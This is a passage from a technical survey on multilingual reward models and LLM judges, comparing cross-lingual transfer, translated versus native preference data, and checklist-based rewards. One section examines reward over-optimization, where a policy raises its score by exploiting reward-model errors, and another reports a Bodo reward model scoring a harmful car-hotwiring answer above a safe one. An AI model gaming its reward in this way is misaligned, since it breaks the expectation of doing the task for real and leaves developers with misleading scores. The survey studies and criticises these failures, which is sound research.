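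Google's PaLM-2-L, an LLM judge, evaluated best-of-64 summaries from all 36 combinations of reward model and policy. The reward models averaged a win rate of 58.7% in their own language and 58.8% in the other five. Win rates fell below 50% in four combinations, where the Russian and Vietnamese reward models made German and English summaries slightly worse. English was the best source language, and in each of the other five languages the English reward model beat the one trained in that language by 3.7 to 7.1 points. A reward model trained on English and German together did no better than the English one.

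Transferring the reward model doesn't remove the need for example answers in the target language. When Wu and colleagues trained the starting policy on machine-translated English examples, best-of-64 with the English reward model won only 14% to 47% of comparisons against a policy trained on real target-language examples. This was partly because the English summaries covered different kinds of text, so their style didn't match. PPO did better, winning 52% to 60% of comparisons in every language except German.

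### Whether a foreign reward model is harder to exploit

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in another language can beat one trained in the policy's own language because it is harder to over-optimize. A policy over-optimizes when it raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model without writing better answers. Suppose a Turkish reward model overrates certain Turkish words because they happened to appear in well-rated summaries. A Turkish policy can learn to use those words more. An English reward model may also overrate certain English words, but a Turkish policy rarely writes them.

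To test this, Wu and colleagues tried to predict each reward model's scores using only how often each word appeared in a summary. If the explanation is right, these word counts should predict scores better when a reward model judges summaries in its own language. They predicted scores only slightly better, explaining 65% of the variation (R² = 0.65) when the reward model and the summaries were in the same language, and 63% when they were not. A gap this small can hardly explain differences of several points in win rate.

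A second piece of evidence comes from a comparison in which Wu and colleagues translated the source-language ratings data into the target language and trained a reward model on it. Over the 30 language pairs, direct transfer had an average win rate of 58.8%, against 57.5% for the translated reward model. Both were trained on the same judgments, but the translated model works in the policy's language and should therefore be easier to exploit. However, translation errors would produce the same result, and the breakdown by language fits them better. About three quarters of direct transfer's total advantage comes from the five pairs with English as the source, where the translated reward model was trained on text translated out of English. With English as the target, the translated reward models did better, averaging 51.5% against 49.9% for direct transfer, and over-optimization does not explain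 that reversal.

The averages also count against the explanation. If being foreign protected a reward model from over-optimization, foreign reward models should do better overall, but with PPO and GPT-4 as the judge, they averaged 58.4%, against 59.0% for own-language ones. The advantage in the best-of-64 results is specific to the English reward model. On the five other languages it averaged 64.7%, while the remaining foreign ones averaged 59.6%, about the same as the languages' own reward models (59.3%). English had by far the most rated summaries, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it may also have had more and better annotators. They also tested for over-optimization directly by checking whether policies that had moved further from the starting point did worse, and found no clear relation.

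Zhang and colleagues, who built the cultural benchmark CARB, report a possible case of over-optimization in multilingual training. They trained a policy with GRPO for 250 steps, using a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge as the reward model. The reward peaked near step 100, then fell as the policy's outputs became more random. They interpret this as the policy exploiting the judge. But in over-optimization the score usually keeps rising while quality falls, so a falling score could equally mean training had become unstable.

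### English preference pairs against their translations

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They used two base models of 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and tested the reward models on translations of RewardBench. The last two columns show how much higher or lower the English-trained model scored in two of the four categories.

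| Test language | Base model | Trained on translated pairs | Trained on English pairs | Change in chat | Change in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | Llama | 75.0% | 79.3% | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| Spanish | Qwen | 75.5% | 78.1% | +2.0 | +5.4 |
| Italian | Llama | 73.0% | 79.0% | +7.6 | +9.4 |
| Italian | Qwen | 75.8% | 79.0% | +6.1 | +3.2 |
| Korean | Llama | 67.3% | 71.6% | +0.2 | +12.9 |
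| Korean | Qwen | 68.5% | 72.8% | +2.3 | +12.2 |
| Chinese | Llama | 65.6% | 70.2% | −14.0 | +26.7 |
| Chinese | Qwen | 69.4% | 72.2% | −11.1 | +16.9 |

Training on English pairs gave the better average in all eight cases. In Chinese, though, the English-trained models did much worse on ordinary chat than the models trained on Chinese translations, getting only 54.7% and 58.7% of pairs right. Their higher reasoning scores more than made up for this, and without that category they would trail by two to three points. The Llama model trained on Chinese translations was close to chance on reasoning (52.6%), perhaps because machine translation damages code and mathematics.

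Both reward models in this comparison were trained on preferences between English answers, which were machine-translated into Korean for the Korean model. The experiment therefore shows that English pairs were more useful in the original than in translation. It does not compare English pairs with the preferences of Korean speakers judging Korean answers.

The summarization data of Wu and colleagues come closer to testing whether judgments made in the target language help, because people rated summaries in each language. These judgments did help: reward models correctly labelled an average of 70.2% of summaries as good or bad in their own language and 66.7% in the others. (Always giving the more common label would have scored 59.1%.) The advantage disappears when there is too little training data in the target language. The Russian dialogue reward model, trained on only 2,627 pairs, ranked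 64.4% of Russian pairs correctly, while the English one, trained on 22,076 pairs, ranked 76.3% correctly. Higher accuracy did not reliably produce better policies. For summaries, the ranking of source languages by accuracy was almost unrelated to their ranking by win rate (a rank correlation of 0.1).

Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy learned from these pairs with DPO. The English reward model raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. In three of the four languages it beat the reward model trained on translations, and in Chinese the two tied.

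A similar experiment found the opposite, with translated training pairs giving better results than the English originals. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) took pairs of answers from three Reddit forums (on legal advice, science and simple explanations) and translated them into Korean, Thai and Chinese. On translated test pairs, a reward model trained on the English pairs averaged 62.0%, one trained on the translated pairs averaged 65.9%, and one trained on both averaged 67.9%. The base model, Gemma 2B, was smaller than those of Hong and colleagues and had been trained mainly on English text, so it may have had less to transfer. The same program translated the training and test pairs, which could favour a reward model trained on its output.

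### What carries over between languages

Transfer relies on the similar representations that a multilingual model gives to texts with the same meaning. Hong and colleagues argue that training a reward model can damage these representations, and that English training damages them least. To measure the damage, they feed the same passage to a reward model in five languages and record the internal state at the end of each version. This gives five long lists of numbers, which they stack into a matrix. The singular values of the matrix, σ₁ to σ₅, describe how the five versions spread out over different directions, with σ₁ the largest. The measure is

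share of the largest = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

If all five versions have the same internal state, the share is 1. If their internal states point in unrelated directions and are equally long, it is 0.2. A rise toward 1 during training means the representations have collapsed into one another. The English reward models stayed closest to their base models on this measure, and the Korean ones moved furthest toward collapse. Collapse was also stronger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama lost more accuracy from training on translations.

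The measure is limited because it compares only translations of the same passage. A model that represented only meaning would also score 1, and it should transfer perfectly. A high share can therefore mean either that the model has lost useful distinctions or that its representations no longer depend on the language.

Wu and Choudhury deliberately push the languages together. Their method, DIAL, gives a reward model a second output, a critic that learns to tell English from Korean texts by their internal representations. The rest of the model learns to make the critic fail while still ranking the English pairs correctly. This needs Korean text but no Korean preferences. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 66.1%, as high as with translated preference pairs. They also derive a bound on the error in the target language:

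target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × distance between the languages

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution of texts into the other, and K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar texts. The bound assumes that one true standard of quality applies in both languages. Matching the overall distributions also doesn't guarantee that good Korean answers end up near good English answers rather than bad ones.

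DIAL's results suggest that similar representations are not harmful in themselves. Their effect probably depends on whether good and bad answers stay distinguishable when the differences between languages shrink. DIAL trains the model to distinguish good answers from bad ones on the English pairs, but the collapse measure does not test whether they remain distinguishable.

Some of what transfers may be as crude as a preference about length. In the dialogue task of Wu and colleagues, a rule based only on which answer was longer picked the preferred one in 66.1% of English, 68.1% of Spanish and 71.1% of Russian pairs, about as often as many of the reward models did. The reward models agreed with this rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracies alone. Length is easy to detect in any language, so a reward model can carry that preference into Russian without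 understanding much of the text. The agreement is far from complete, though, so length can't be the whole explanation.

### Reading a reward off an English DPO model

A policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward, as explained earlier, and developers can apply this reward to other languages too. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, do this by scoring a Spanish answer as a reply to the English version of its prompt:

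score = β log [π(y|x′) / π_ref(y|x′)] − α|y|

Here π is the model after DPO training on English pairs, π_ref is the model before that training, y is the Spanish answer, and x′ is the English prompt with an added instruction to answer only in Spanish. The last term penalises length, with α set so that high- and low-scoring answers are about equally long. English DPO changed how the model responds to English prompts, so using an English prompt keeps the reward close to the conditions in which the model learned it.

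Yang and colleagues compared this score with three alternatives on 100 pairs of answers per language, with GPT-4o deciding which answer was better.

| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit reward, English prompt | 71% | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Implicit reward, prompt in the answer's language | 71% | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
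| Implicit reward, answer translated into English | 71% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Separate reward model trained on multilingual chats | 65% | 62% | 61% | 62% | 63% |

The method in the second row is the direct counterpart of the transfer in the 2024 studies, and it does only a little better than chance outside English. Switching to an English prompt adds 5 to 13 points. Translating the answers makes the reward useless, possibly because the language model had to translate them itself.

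These accuracies overstate the first method's reliability, because Yang and colleagues built the pairs from the answers it had scored highest and lowest, where it should be most reliable. Each figure also has a margin of error of about ten points, so the method's average lead over the separate reward model (66% to 63%) means little. The order of the three implicit rewards is better supported, because it reappeared when Yang and colleagues trained a policy with each of them. After one round, the English-prompt reward had raised length-adjusted win rates by 3.2 to 5.5 points. Using the prompt's own language gave gains ranging from 4.1 points in French to almost nothing in German, and translating the answers made the policy worse in every language except English.

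The full method repeats this process. Llama 3 8B, already trained with DPO on English, writes ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts in each of the five languages, scores them, and learns from the best and worst. After two rounds, its average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. Adjusted for length, it rose from 12.3% to 18.2%, so much of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

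### Larger models since 2024

The reward models in the 2024 experiments had only a few billion parameters. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) covers larger ones, comparing LLM judges trained only on English data with judges trained on many languages. The judges include R3 and mR3, two series built on the Qwen3 models, and Nvidia's Nemotron.

| Judge | Training languages | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | RewardBench (English) |
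| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R3, 4B | English | 84.6% | 87.5% |
| mR3, 4B | 72 | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| R3, 8B | English | 85.9% | 88.8% |
| mR3, 8B | 72 | 88.4% | 90.5% |
| R3, 14B | English | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| mR3, 14B | 72 | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| Nemotron, 49B | English | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Nemotron Multilingual, 49B | 13 | 89.0% | 89.6% |

The English-only Nemotron judge scores only half a point lower in the 23 translated languages than in English. Multilingual training adds 3.0 points at 4 billion parameters but only 0.8 at 49 billion, where the gain in English is about the same. On a test of Indonesian preferences, the English-only Nemotron judge leads 69.6% to 68.4%. The R3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multilingual training, because the mR3 judges were also trained on many more examples (100,000, against 4,000 or 14,000 for the R3 judges).

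A strong judge trained only in English works in other languages mainly because its base model already does, and very little of this accuracy comes from the English training. Qwen3-14B scores 88.5% on M-RewardBench before any judge training. Training it in English raised its English accuracy from 89.7% to 91.0% but left its accuracy in the other languages at 88.1%.

Training on English also seems to be enough in most cases for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, 2025) trained 7-billion-parameter scorers on English data, on its translation into one other language, or on seven languages together. Each scorer then picked the best of 64 solutions to competition mathematics problems. The table gives the share of correct picks for each of the three models that wrote the solutions,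 averaged over the seven training languages.

| Model writing the solutions | Scorer trained on the test language | Scorer trained on English | Scorer trained on seven languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMath Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Math | 43.3% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 55.1% | 54.9% | 55.6% |

The differences are small for a test of 500 problems. Even in Swahili, the English scorer came within 0.2 points of the Swahili one each time. Both picked a correct solution only 25% to 29% of the time, which suggests that the models writing the solutions limited accuracy more than the scorers did.

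Similarity between languages does not predict which source will work best. A scorer trained on Russian outperformed the other single-language scorers in French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai, none of which is Slavic or written in Cyrillic. Wu and colleagues tested whether 123 features of grammar and sound were related to transfer, and found no statistically significant relation after correcting for the number of tests.

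### Where transfer fails

Mathematics is a favourable case for transfer, but results are less encouraging for open-ended answers in low-resource languages. Two rounds of training with Yang and colleagues' method raised the win rate from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. A reward can only favour some of the policy's answers over others, which helps little if the policy writes poor Swahili. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of policy training, also reports strong transfer overall but less for Swahili and Telugu.

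The clearest failures are in four Indian languages. In *Relic*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated three English preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, corrected the translations by hand, and tested two scalar reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They chose these models because both performed well in better-resourced Indian languages such as Hindi. The table summarises the six accuracies for each language (two models on three datasets).

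| Language | Lowest | Highest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodo | 50.3% | 54.6% | 52.6% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| Manipuri | 46.5% | 59.3% | 51.2% |
| Odia | 50.1% | 62.5% | 54.9% |

All four averages are close to chance. Some of these pairs are hard to rank even in English, so language doesn't explain the whole gap from a perfect score. But on the dataset of safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter model separates the two kinds clearly in English and reasonably well in Hindi, while in Bodo their scores overlap almost completely. For a question about hotwiring cars, the model gave the harmful Bodo answer −2.45 and the safe one −3.64, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer the harmful answer.

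Ghosal and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe answers in Santali were thoroughly mixed. A reward model's final layer can only score differences that the layers below it represent, so in Santali it has little basis for scoring safe answers above unsafe ones.

Adding well-chosen examples to the prompt helps. In Relic, a retrieval program searches labelled answers in related, better-resourced languages such as Hindi and Bengali, and places a few good and bad ones before the answer to be scored. The average over all four languages rose from 52.7% to 65.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the Santali safety pairs rose from 43.8% to 67.9%. Randomly chosen examples did not help. The retrieval program must be trained on labelled answers in the low-resource language to choose examples well, so a developer still needs some judgments in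 Santali, though not full preference pairs. Some of the improvement may come from what the retrieval program has learned about good answers rather than from the reward model. Larger judges may do better in these languages without examples, but high scores in Hindi are not evidence that they will.

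## Training reward models on translated, synthetic and native data

A developer needs preference pairs in Santali if an English reward model fails in that language, and may also want Korean pairs if the model only does worse in Korean. Machine-translating English pairs is the cheapest option, but developers can also have a language model write new pairs in the target language or pay speakers to compare answers. Wu and colleagues point out that example answers often come from existing datasets or a language model, while preference data in principle require human judgments. Ideally, developers also collect new judgments periodically to avoid over-optimization, which adds to the cost.

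### How translation can spoil a preference pair

Suppose an American asks an assistant, "My boss wants me to work on Thanksgiving. What should I text her?" An annotator prefers "I'm sorry, I can't do Thursday, but I'd be happy to cover Friday" to "Can't do Thursday. Find someone else." A developer then machine-translates the prompt and both answers into Korean and keeps the annotator's preference label.

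The translation program might drop the "can't" from the polite answer, so that the message says the sender will come in on Thursday. The curt answer still refuses, as the user wanted, so it is now the better of the two. But it is still labeled as rejected, so training teaches the reward model to prefer an answer that does the opposite of what the user asked.

If such errors are random, they mostly shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose translation reverses a share ε of the pairs. An answer that should win with probability p then wins in the training data with probability

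(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p)

With p = 90% and ε = 10%, this comes to 82%. Under Bradley–Terry, 90% corresponds to a score gap of 2.20 and 82% to a gap of 1.52, so the reward model still learns the right order, but with less confidence than in English. Systematic errors do more damage. If the program regularly drops negations from polite refusals, the reward model learns to prefer messages that give in.

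Translation can lose tone even when it keeps the facts. Korean verb endings show how polite a speaker is being, and English verbs don't, so a program translating from English has to choose an ending. If it uses the same polite ending in both answers, the curt message becomes a courteous request to find someone else. The two answers are then almost equally good, but the label still records a clear preference, so training rewards whatever difference is left, which here is mainly length.

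Even a perfect Korean translation of a question about refusing a boss at Thanksgiving would be a poor training example. Thanksgiving is not a public holiday in Korea, so few Korean employees will ever need the advice. The closest Korean question would be about Chuseok, the autumn holiday when families gather. The best way to refuse a boss may also be different in Korea, but the label is based on what an American annotator thought an American should write.

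Finally, suppose the developer notices the missing "can't" and has a language model write a new polite answer directly in Korean, but keeps the machine translation of the curt one. The chosen answer is now both more tactful and more natural, because the rejected one has traces of translation (translationese). Let the score be

r = a × tact + b × naturalness

with both qualities equal to 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. A reward model with a = 2 and b = 0 has a score gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13 on this pair, and so does one with a = 0 and b = 2. They differ only on new pairs. Given a tactful message in stilted Korean and a rude one in natural Korean, the model that scores tact gives the tactful message an 88% chance of winning, while the model that scores naturalness gives it 12%.

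In MM-Eval's safety pairs and the preference data for the multilingual Aya models, translated answers are unevenly split between preferred and rejected, so a reward model can use signs of translation as a cue. In the Aya data, translated answers were mostly rejected. Translating both answers removes the cue, but a Korean reward model is then trained on no natural Korean. Better translation programs make fewer errors, and Gureja and colleagues found that reward models are more accurate on better translations, but these programs can't fix a prompt that asks about the wrong country's holidays.

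### Preferences collected from people

Okapi, a large early collection from 2023, relied on translated rankings. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still trains on it and gives its size per language as 52,000 instructions with answers, 42,000 preference comparisons and 64,000 instructions for reinforcement learning. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) describes the early results as poor and notes that massively multilingual models with no preference training did better. The base models in that comparison differed, though, so the translated data may not be the cause.

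Other projects collected their data from people. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf et al. (2023) recruited volunteers from around the world to write and rate conversations. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng et al. (2025) hired annotators through a translation company and required them to be fluent in the language. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous et al. (2025) asked native speakers to rate answers to questions about their own culture.

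| Dataset | Languages | Size | Judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant | 35 | 461,292 ratings, 161,443 messages | More than 13,500 volunteers |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 13 | 8,063 comparisons | Three to five fluent annotators per comparison |
| CARE | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese | 31,700 answers to 3,490 questions | Nine native speakers, and nine more who checked a sample |

OpenAssistant is by far the largest, but Wang and colleagues consider its quality low because the volunteers worked with limited quality control. Wang and colleagues took their own prompts from conversations that users had with ChatGPT before April 2023, so the Korean prompts are questions that people actually asked in Korean. Chinese accounts for 30% of the comparisons (about 2,400) and Indonesian for 2% (about 170). All 13 languages are widely used, and none is from Africa or South Asia.

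Wang and colleagues measured agreement among the HelpSteer3 annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual part and 0.896 for the general English part. These values are high, but Wang and colleagues calculated them after cleaning the data, and they would be lower on the raw annotations. For each comparison, they kept the three annotations that agreed most, and they dropped the comparison if even those were far apart.

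For CARE, additional annotators re-rated the answers to 75 questions per culture. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese. However, only two people rated the full set of Arabic answers and one more rated the 75-question sample, so their close agreement does not show that they represent Arabic speakers from Morocco to Iraq.

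CARE also shows how little existing data in other languages concerns local life. Guo and colleagues searched 14,210 Arabic examples written by native speakers in the Aya dataset and found only 457 about culture. Many of the others were general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has. To collect more cultural questions, they asked Chinese, Arab and Japanese students living abroad to look for social media posts about culture shock and turn them into questions about customs that people at home take for granted.

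Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the multilingual part of HelpSteer3 and another on the English parts, then tested both on English benchmarks. The multilingual model did better on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%) and worse on JudgeBench (69.4% against 73.7%). It was also much less sensitive to length. When they made only the wrong answers longer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the English model's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. Yet the English reward model produced the better policy. It raised a Llama model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult English questions, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it to 69.8. Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, and such judges tend to favour long answers, so some of that lead may be due to style.

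None of these tests shows whether Korean preferences make a better reward model for Korean. The Nemotron judges, which Nvidia trained on the same data, provide partial evidence. Adding the multilingual part of the data produced the small gain on M-RewardBench and the small loss on Indonesian preferences described earlier. It also raised accuracy on MM-Eval by 0.8 points, according to Anugraha and colleagues.

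### Translated and native data compared

Guo and colleagues compared the two sources by training four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO on CARE, on two translated English datasets (OpenOrca and UltraFeedback), or on HelpSteer3. They asked each model 150 questions per culture, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 against a human reference. The table gives the average grade of the four models.

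| Preference data | Origin | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 3.84 | 5.27 | 3.46 |
| OpenOrca | Translated, general topics | 3.99 | 5.11 | 3.25 |
| UltraFeedback | Translated, general topics | 4.18 | 5.35 | Not tested |
| HelpSteer3 | Native, general topics | Not tested | 5.03 | 3.42 |
| CARE | Native, cultural topics | 4.29 | 5.75 | 3.68 |

Training on CARE produced the highest average in all three languages, even though the translated datasets are mostly larger. But CARE's training questions cover the same cultural topics as the test questions, and the HelpSteer3 results suggest that this explains much of its lead. HelpSteer3 also contains native judgments, but on general topics, and training on it left the models slightly worse than no preference training. (It supplied only about 200 Japanese pairs, so the Japanese result is weak evidence.) In Arabic,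 translated UltraFeedback produced three quarters as much improvement as CARE. A fair test of native judgments would have native speakers and English speakers label the same questions, which this comparison does not do.

Preference data also help less than exposure to the language. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.63 on the Japanese questions, and training on the CARE preference data raised this to 3.11. A version that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text scored 5.69 before training on CARE and 6.01 after. Mistral 7B started out knowing little about Chinese foods, places and other cultural entities, and its score on questions about them fell from 3.03 to 2.43 after training on CARE.

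A language model can also write the preference data directly in the target language. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, trained LLM judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on such data in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, along with existing English data. They made it in these steps:

1. Take 1,000 English scoring rubrics, each describing what earns a score from 1 to 5.
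2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write five instructions for each rubric in each language.
3. For each instruction, have Claude write five answers, one aimed at each score, with an explanation of the score in English.
4. Pair the answers, and mark the one with the higher intended score as chosen.

Having Claude write answers to match target scores avoids translation, but no one judges the answers. Each answer is labeled with its target score, so a good answer written for a low score gets the wrong label.

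Pombal and colleagues then compared this data with translations. They started from an English-only recipe and added French, Portuguese and Chinese examples, either translated from English or written directly by Claude. In the last column, each judge picks the best of 30 answers to questions in French, Chinese and Hindi. The figure is the expected win rate of the chosen answers against the policy's ordinary answers.

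| Training data for the 7B judge | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Win rate of picked answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 64.6% | 78.2% | 61.4% |
| English and translations | 62.8% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| English and directly written | 64.8% | 76.9% | 68.7% |

M-RewardBench, which is itself a translation, was the only test on which the judge trained on translations beat the one trained on directly written data. The first judge may have learned to handle translated text, which helps little on text that people write. A translated test can therefore make translated training data look better than it is. Pombal and colleagues suspect that this happened with Hercule, an earlier judge for six languages whose developers trained and tested it on translations.

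The table gives only moderate support for their conclusion that directly written data are crucial. On MM-Eval, these data added just 0.2 points to the English-only recipe's score. In the last column, translations added 5.1 points, most of the 7.3 that directly written data added. Changing the base model added far more, up to 14 points of accuracy on these benchmarks.

Hong and colleagues found that training on English preference pairs worked better than training on their translations, and Pombal and colleagues' MM-Eval results are consistent with this. The finished M-Prometheus judges still improve on their base models when the test is less centred on English. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 77.3% on MM-Eval, against 68.2% for its base model and 71.9% for GPT-4o. It gained most on safety, linguistics and spotting answers that mix languages, while the base models remained better at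 judging chat. On M-RewardBench, the 14-billion-parameter version scored slightly below its base model.

### How mR3 selects its training data

M-Prometheus covers six languages, while the mR3 judges of Anugraha and colleagues cover 72. The researchers collected more than three million examples in 125 languages. Some are human preferences, including HelpSteer3, and others are questions with known answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and safety. GPT-4.1 wrote a scoring rubric for datasets that had none. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged each example three times:

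| Instructions and rubric | Reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| English | English |
| Target language | English |
| Target language | Target language |

Anugraha and colleagues kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. They also discarded examples that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B got right five times out of five. This left 441,199 examples, from which they chose 100,000, giving priority to those that were hardest for the smaller model. They trained the judges to imitate the larger model's reasoning, starting with the easiest of these examples.

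This procedure removes many wrong labels, including those that a bad translation has reversed. But it also removes native speakers' preferences when they differ from GPT-OSS-120B's judgments. If Korean annotators prefer a tone that the model consistently misjudges, the procedure removes the examples that could correct it. If the model reasons badly in some language, few hard examples in that language will pass.

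The resulting judges score a few points higher than their base models. INCLUDE, in the table, contains questions about regional knowledge in 44 languages.

| Judge | MM-Eval | Indonesian preferences | INCLUDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.1% | 68.8% | 61.5% |
| mR3 4B | 82.6% | 72.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.3% | 73.2% | 69.7% |
| mR3 14B | 86.1% | 74.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 72.2% | 71.7% |

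On both preference tests, the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly outperforms the model whose reasoning it imitates. Its largest gain is on RTP-LX, a safety test in 27 languages, where its F1 score rose from 78.4 to 90.2. Both missed cases and false alarms lower the F1 score.

To test whether this helps a policy, Anugraha and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO, using either mR3 14B or the multilingual Nemotron judge to label the preference pairs. On open-ended questions in 23 languages, the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3 and to 47.0% with Nemotron, although mR3 had scored higher on every preference benchmark. On INCLUDE, mR3 helped more, raising accuracy from 65.0% to 68.8%, compared with 66.1% for Nemotron. These results are consistent with the judges' training data, since Nemotron learned entirely from human preferences,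 while much of mR3's data consists of questions with known answers.

### Judging in English or in the answer's language

A judge model can be given instructions in English and write its reasoning in English even when the answer it is judging is in Thai. In mR3, using English for both worked best, closely followed by instructions in the target language with English reasoning. Reasoning in the target language was least accurate but gained the most from training, after which the judges did better with it than their base models had done in English. Reasoning in the target language is therefore a realistic option when users need to read the reasons for a verdict.

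Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, found the same preference for English in Spanish and Basque. They translated 100,000 English examples, each with an answer, a rubric and a score from 1 to 5, and trained judges to predict the score. They translated everything in one version and left the rubric and instructions in English in the other. On tests with English rubrics, the judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the correct scores, compared with 0.56 for those trained with translated rubrics. Pombal and colleagues also got poor results when they trained on translated explanations. A developer can therefore translate only the parts that users would write or read.

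Zubiaga and colleagues then varied the language of the training questions and answers. The table gives the average correlation with the correct scores for three 8-billion-parameter models.

| Training language | Tested in English | Tested in Spanish | Tested in Basque |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No judge training | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| English | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
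| Basque | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

Here, unlike in the experiments of Hong and colleagues, translated training data clearly beat the English originals. But the same translation models had produced both the training data and the first draft of the test, which professional translators then corrected. This overlap could favour judges trained on translations, as in Wu and Choudhury's experiment with Reddit answers. Training on all three languages improved results in Spanish and Basque but worsened them in English, despite using three times as many examples. Training on more languages does not always help. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a judge for six languages that did worse with joint training than with a separate model for each language.

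For Basque, starting from a model already adapted to the language worked better than translating the data. Latxa, a version of Llama trained further for Basque, reached 0.760 after judge training in English, while the ordinary Llama model reached 0.717 after judge training in Basque. Similarly, in CARE's Japanese results, further training on Japanese text helped more than preference data did.

### Checklists and disagreement between languages

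Another approach replaces the overall score with a list of specific checks. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) has a language model write a checklist for each instruction. A grader then scores each answer against the checklist, using a small program for items that code can check, and the scores are used to rank the answers for preference training. For the Thanksgiving question, the items might be whether the message refuses Thursday, offers an alternative, is in Korean and is polite enough for a boss. The method needs a model capable of writing the checklists and grading answers against them, but it needs no human annotation, which makes it attractive for languages with no preference data.

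*Verifying the Subjective* (Sha and Zhu, 2026) uses checklists to reward a policy model in 50 low-resource languages. The checklists combine general reasoning steps with task-specific criteria, and a critique model justifies its verdict on each item. The reward also depends on the quality of the reasoning and whether the policy keeps to one language. Sha and Zhu train the policy on this reward with a version of GRPO and report substantial improvements on seven kinds of open-ended tasks, especially where ordinary reward models do much worse. However, an average over 50 languages can hide some that gain nothing, and Sha and Zhu built the test themselves.

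Checklists make a reward easier to inspect, but the grader still has to understand the language. A program can check whether a message is in Korean, but a model that scores Korean tone badly will also score badly on a checklist item such as "polite enough for a boss".

A judge can also use its own inconsistency across languages to decide when to reconsider a verdict. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, have a judge translate an item into several languages, give a verdict and a reason in each, and measure the share of language pairs with the same verdict. If this share is below 0.8, the judge receives all the verdicts and reasons and tries again, up to three times. With four languages, a single dissenting verdict leaves three of the six pairs in agreement, a share of 0.5, so the judge stops early only if its verdicts are unanimous. Fu and Lu call the judge "self-evolving", but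 its weights never change and it starts afresh with every item.

They tested the method on six sets of questions, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose on all six, by 3.7 points on average. Letting the judge reconsider in one language raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the other languages seem to contribute something. Stronger judges also improved. On questions about cause and effect, GPT-4.1 rose from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 85.5% to 88.6%. A simple majority vote across languages was unreliable and reduced Qwen's accuracy on those questions from 58.6% to 49.0%, about the level of guessing.

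Fu and Lu also argue from an experiment in which they counted an item as solved if the verdict in any language was right. Success on this measure rose steadily as they added languages. But four coin flips would include at least one right verdict 94% of the time, so the rise could come from varied errors rather than knowledge that exists only in some languages. The comparison with reconsidering in one language is better evidence.

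### Who checked the gains

Native speakers produced some of the training data and tests in this research, but they checked few of the reported gains themselves.
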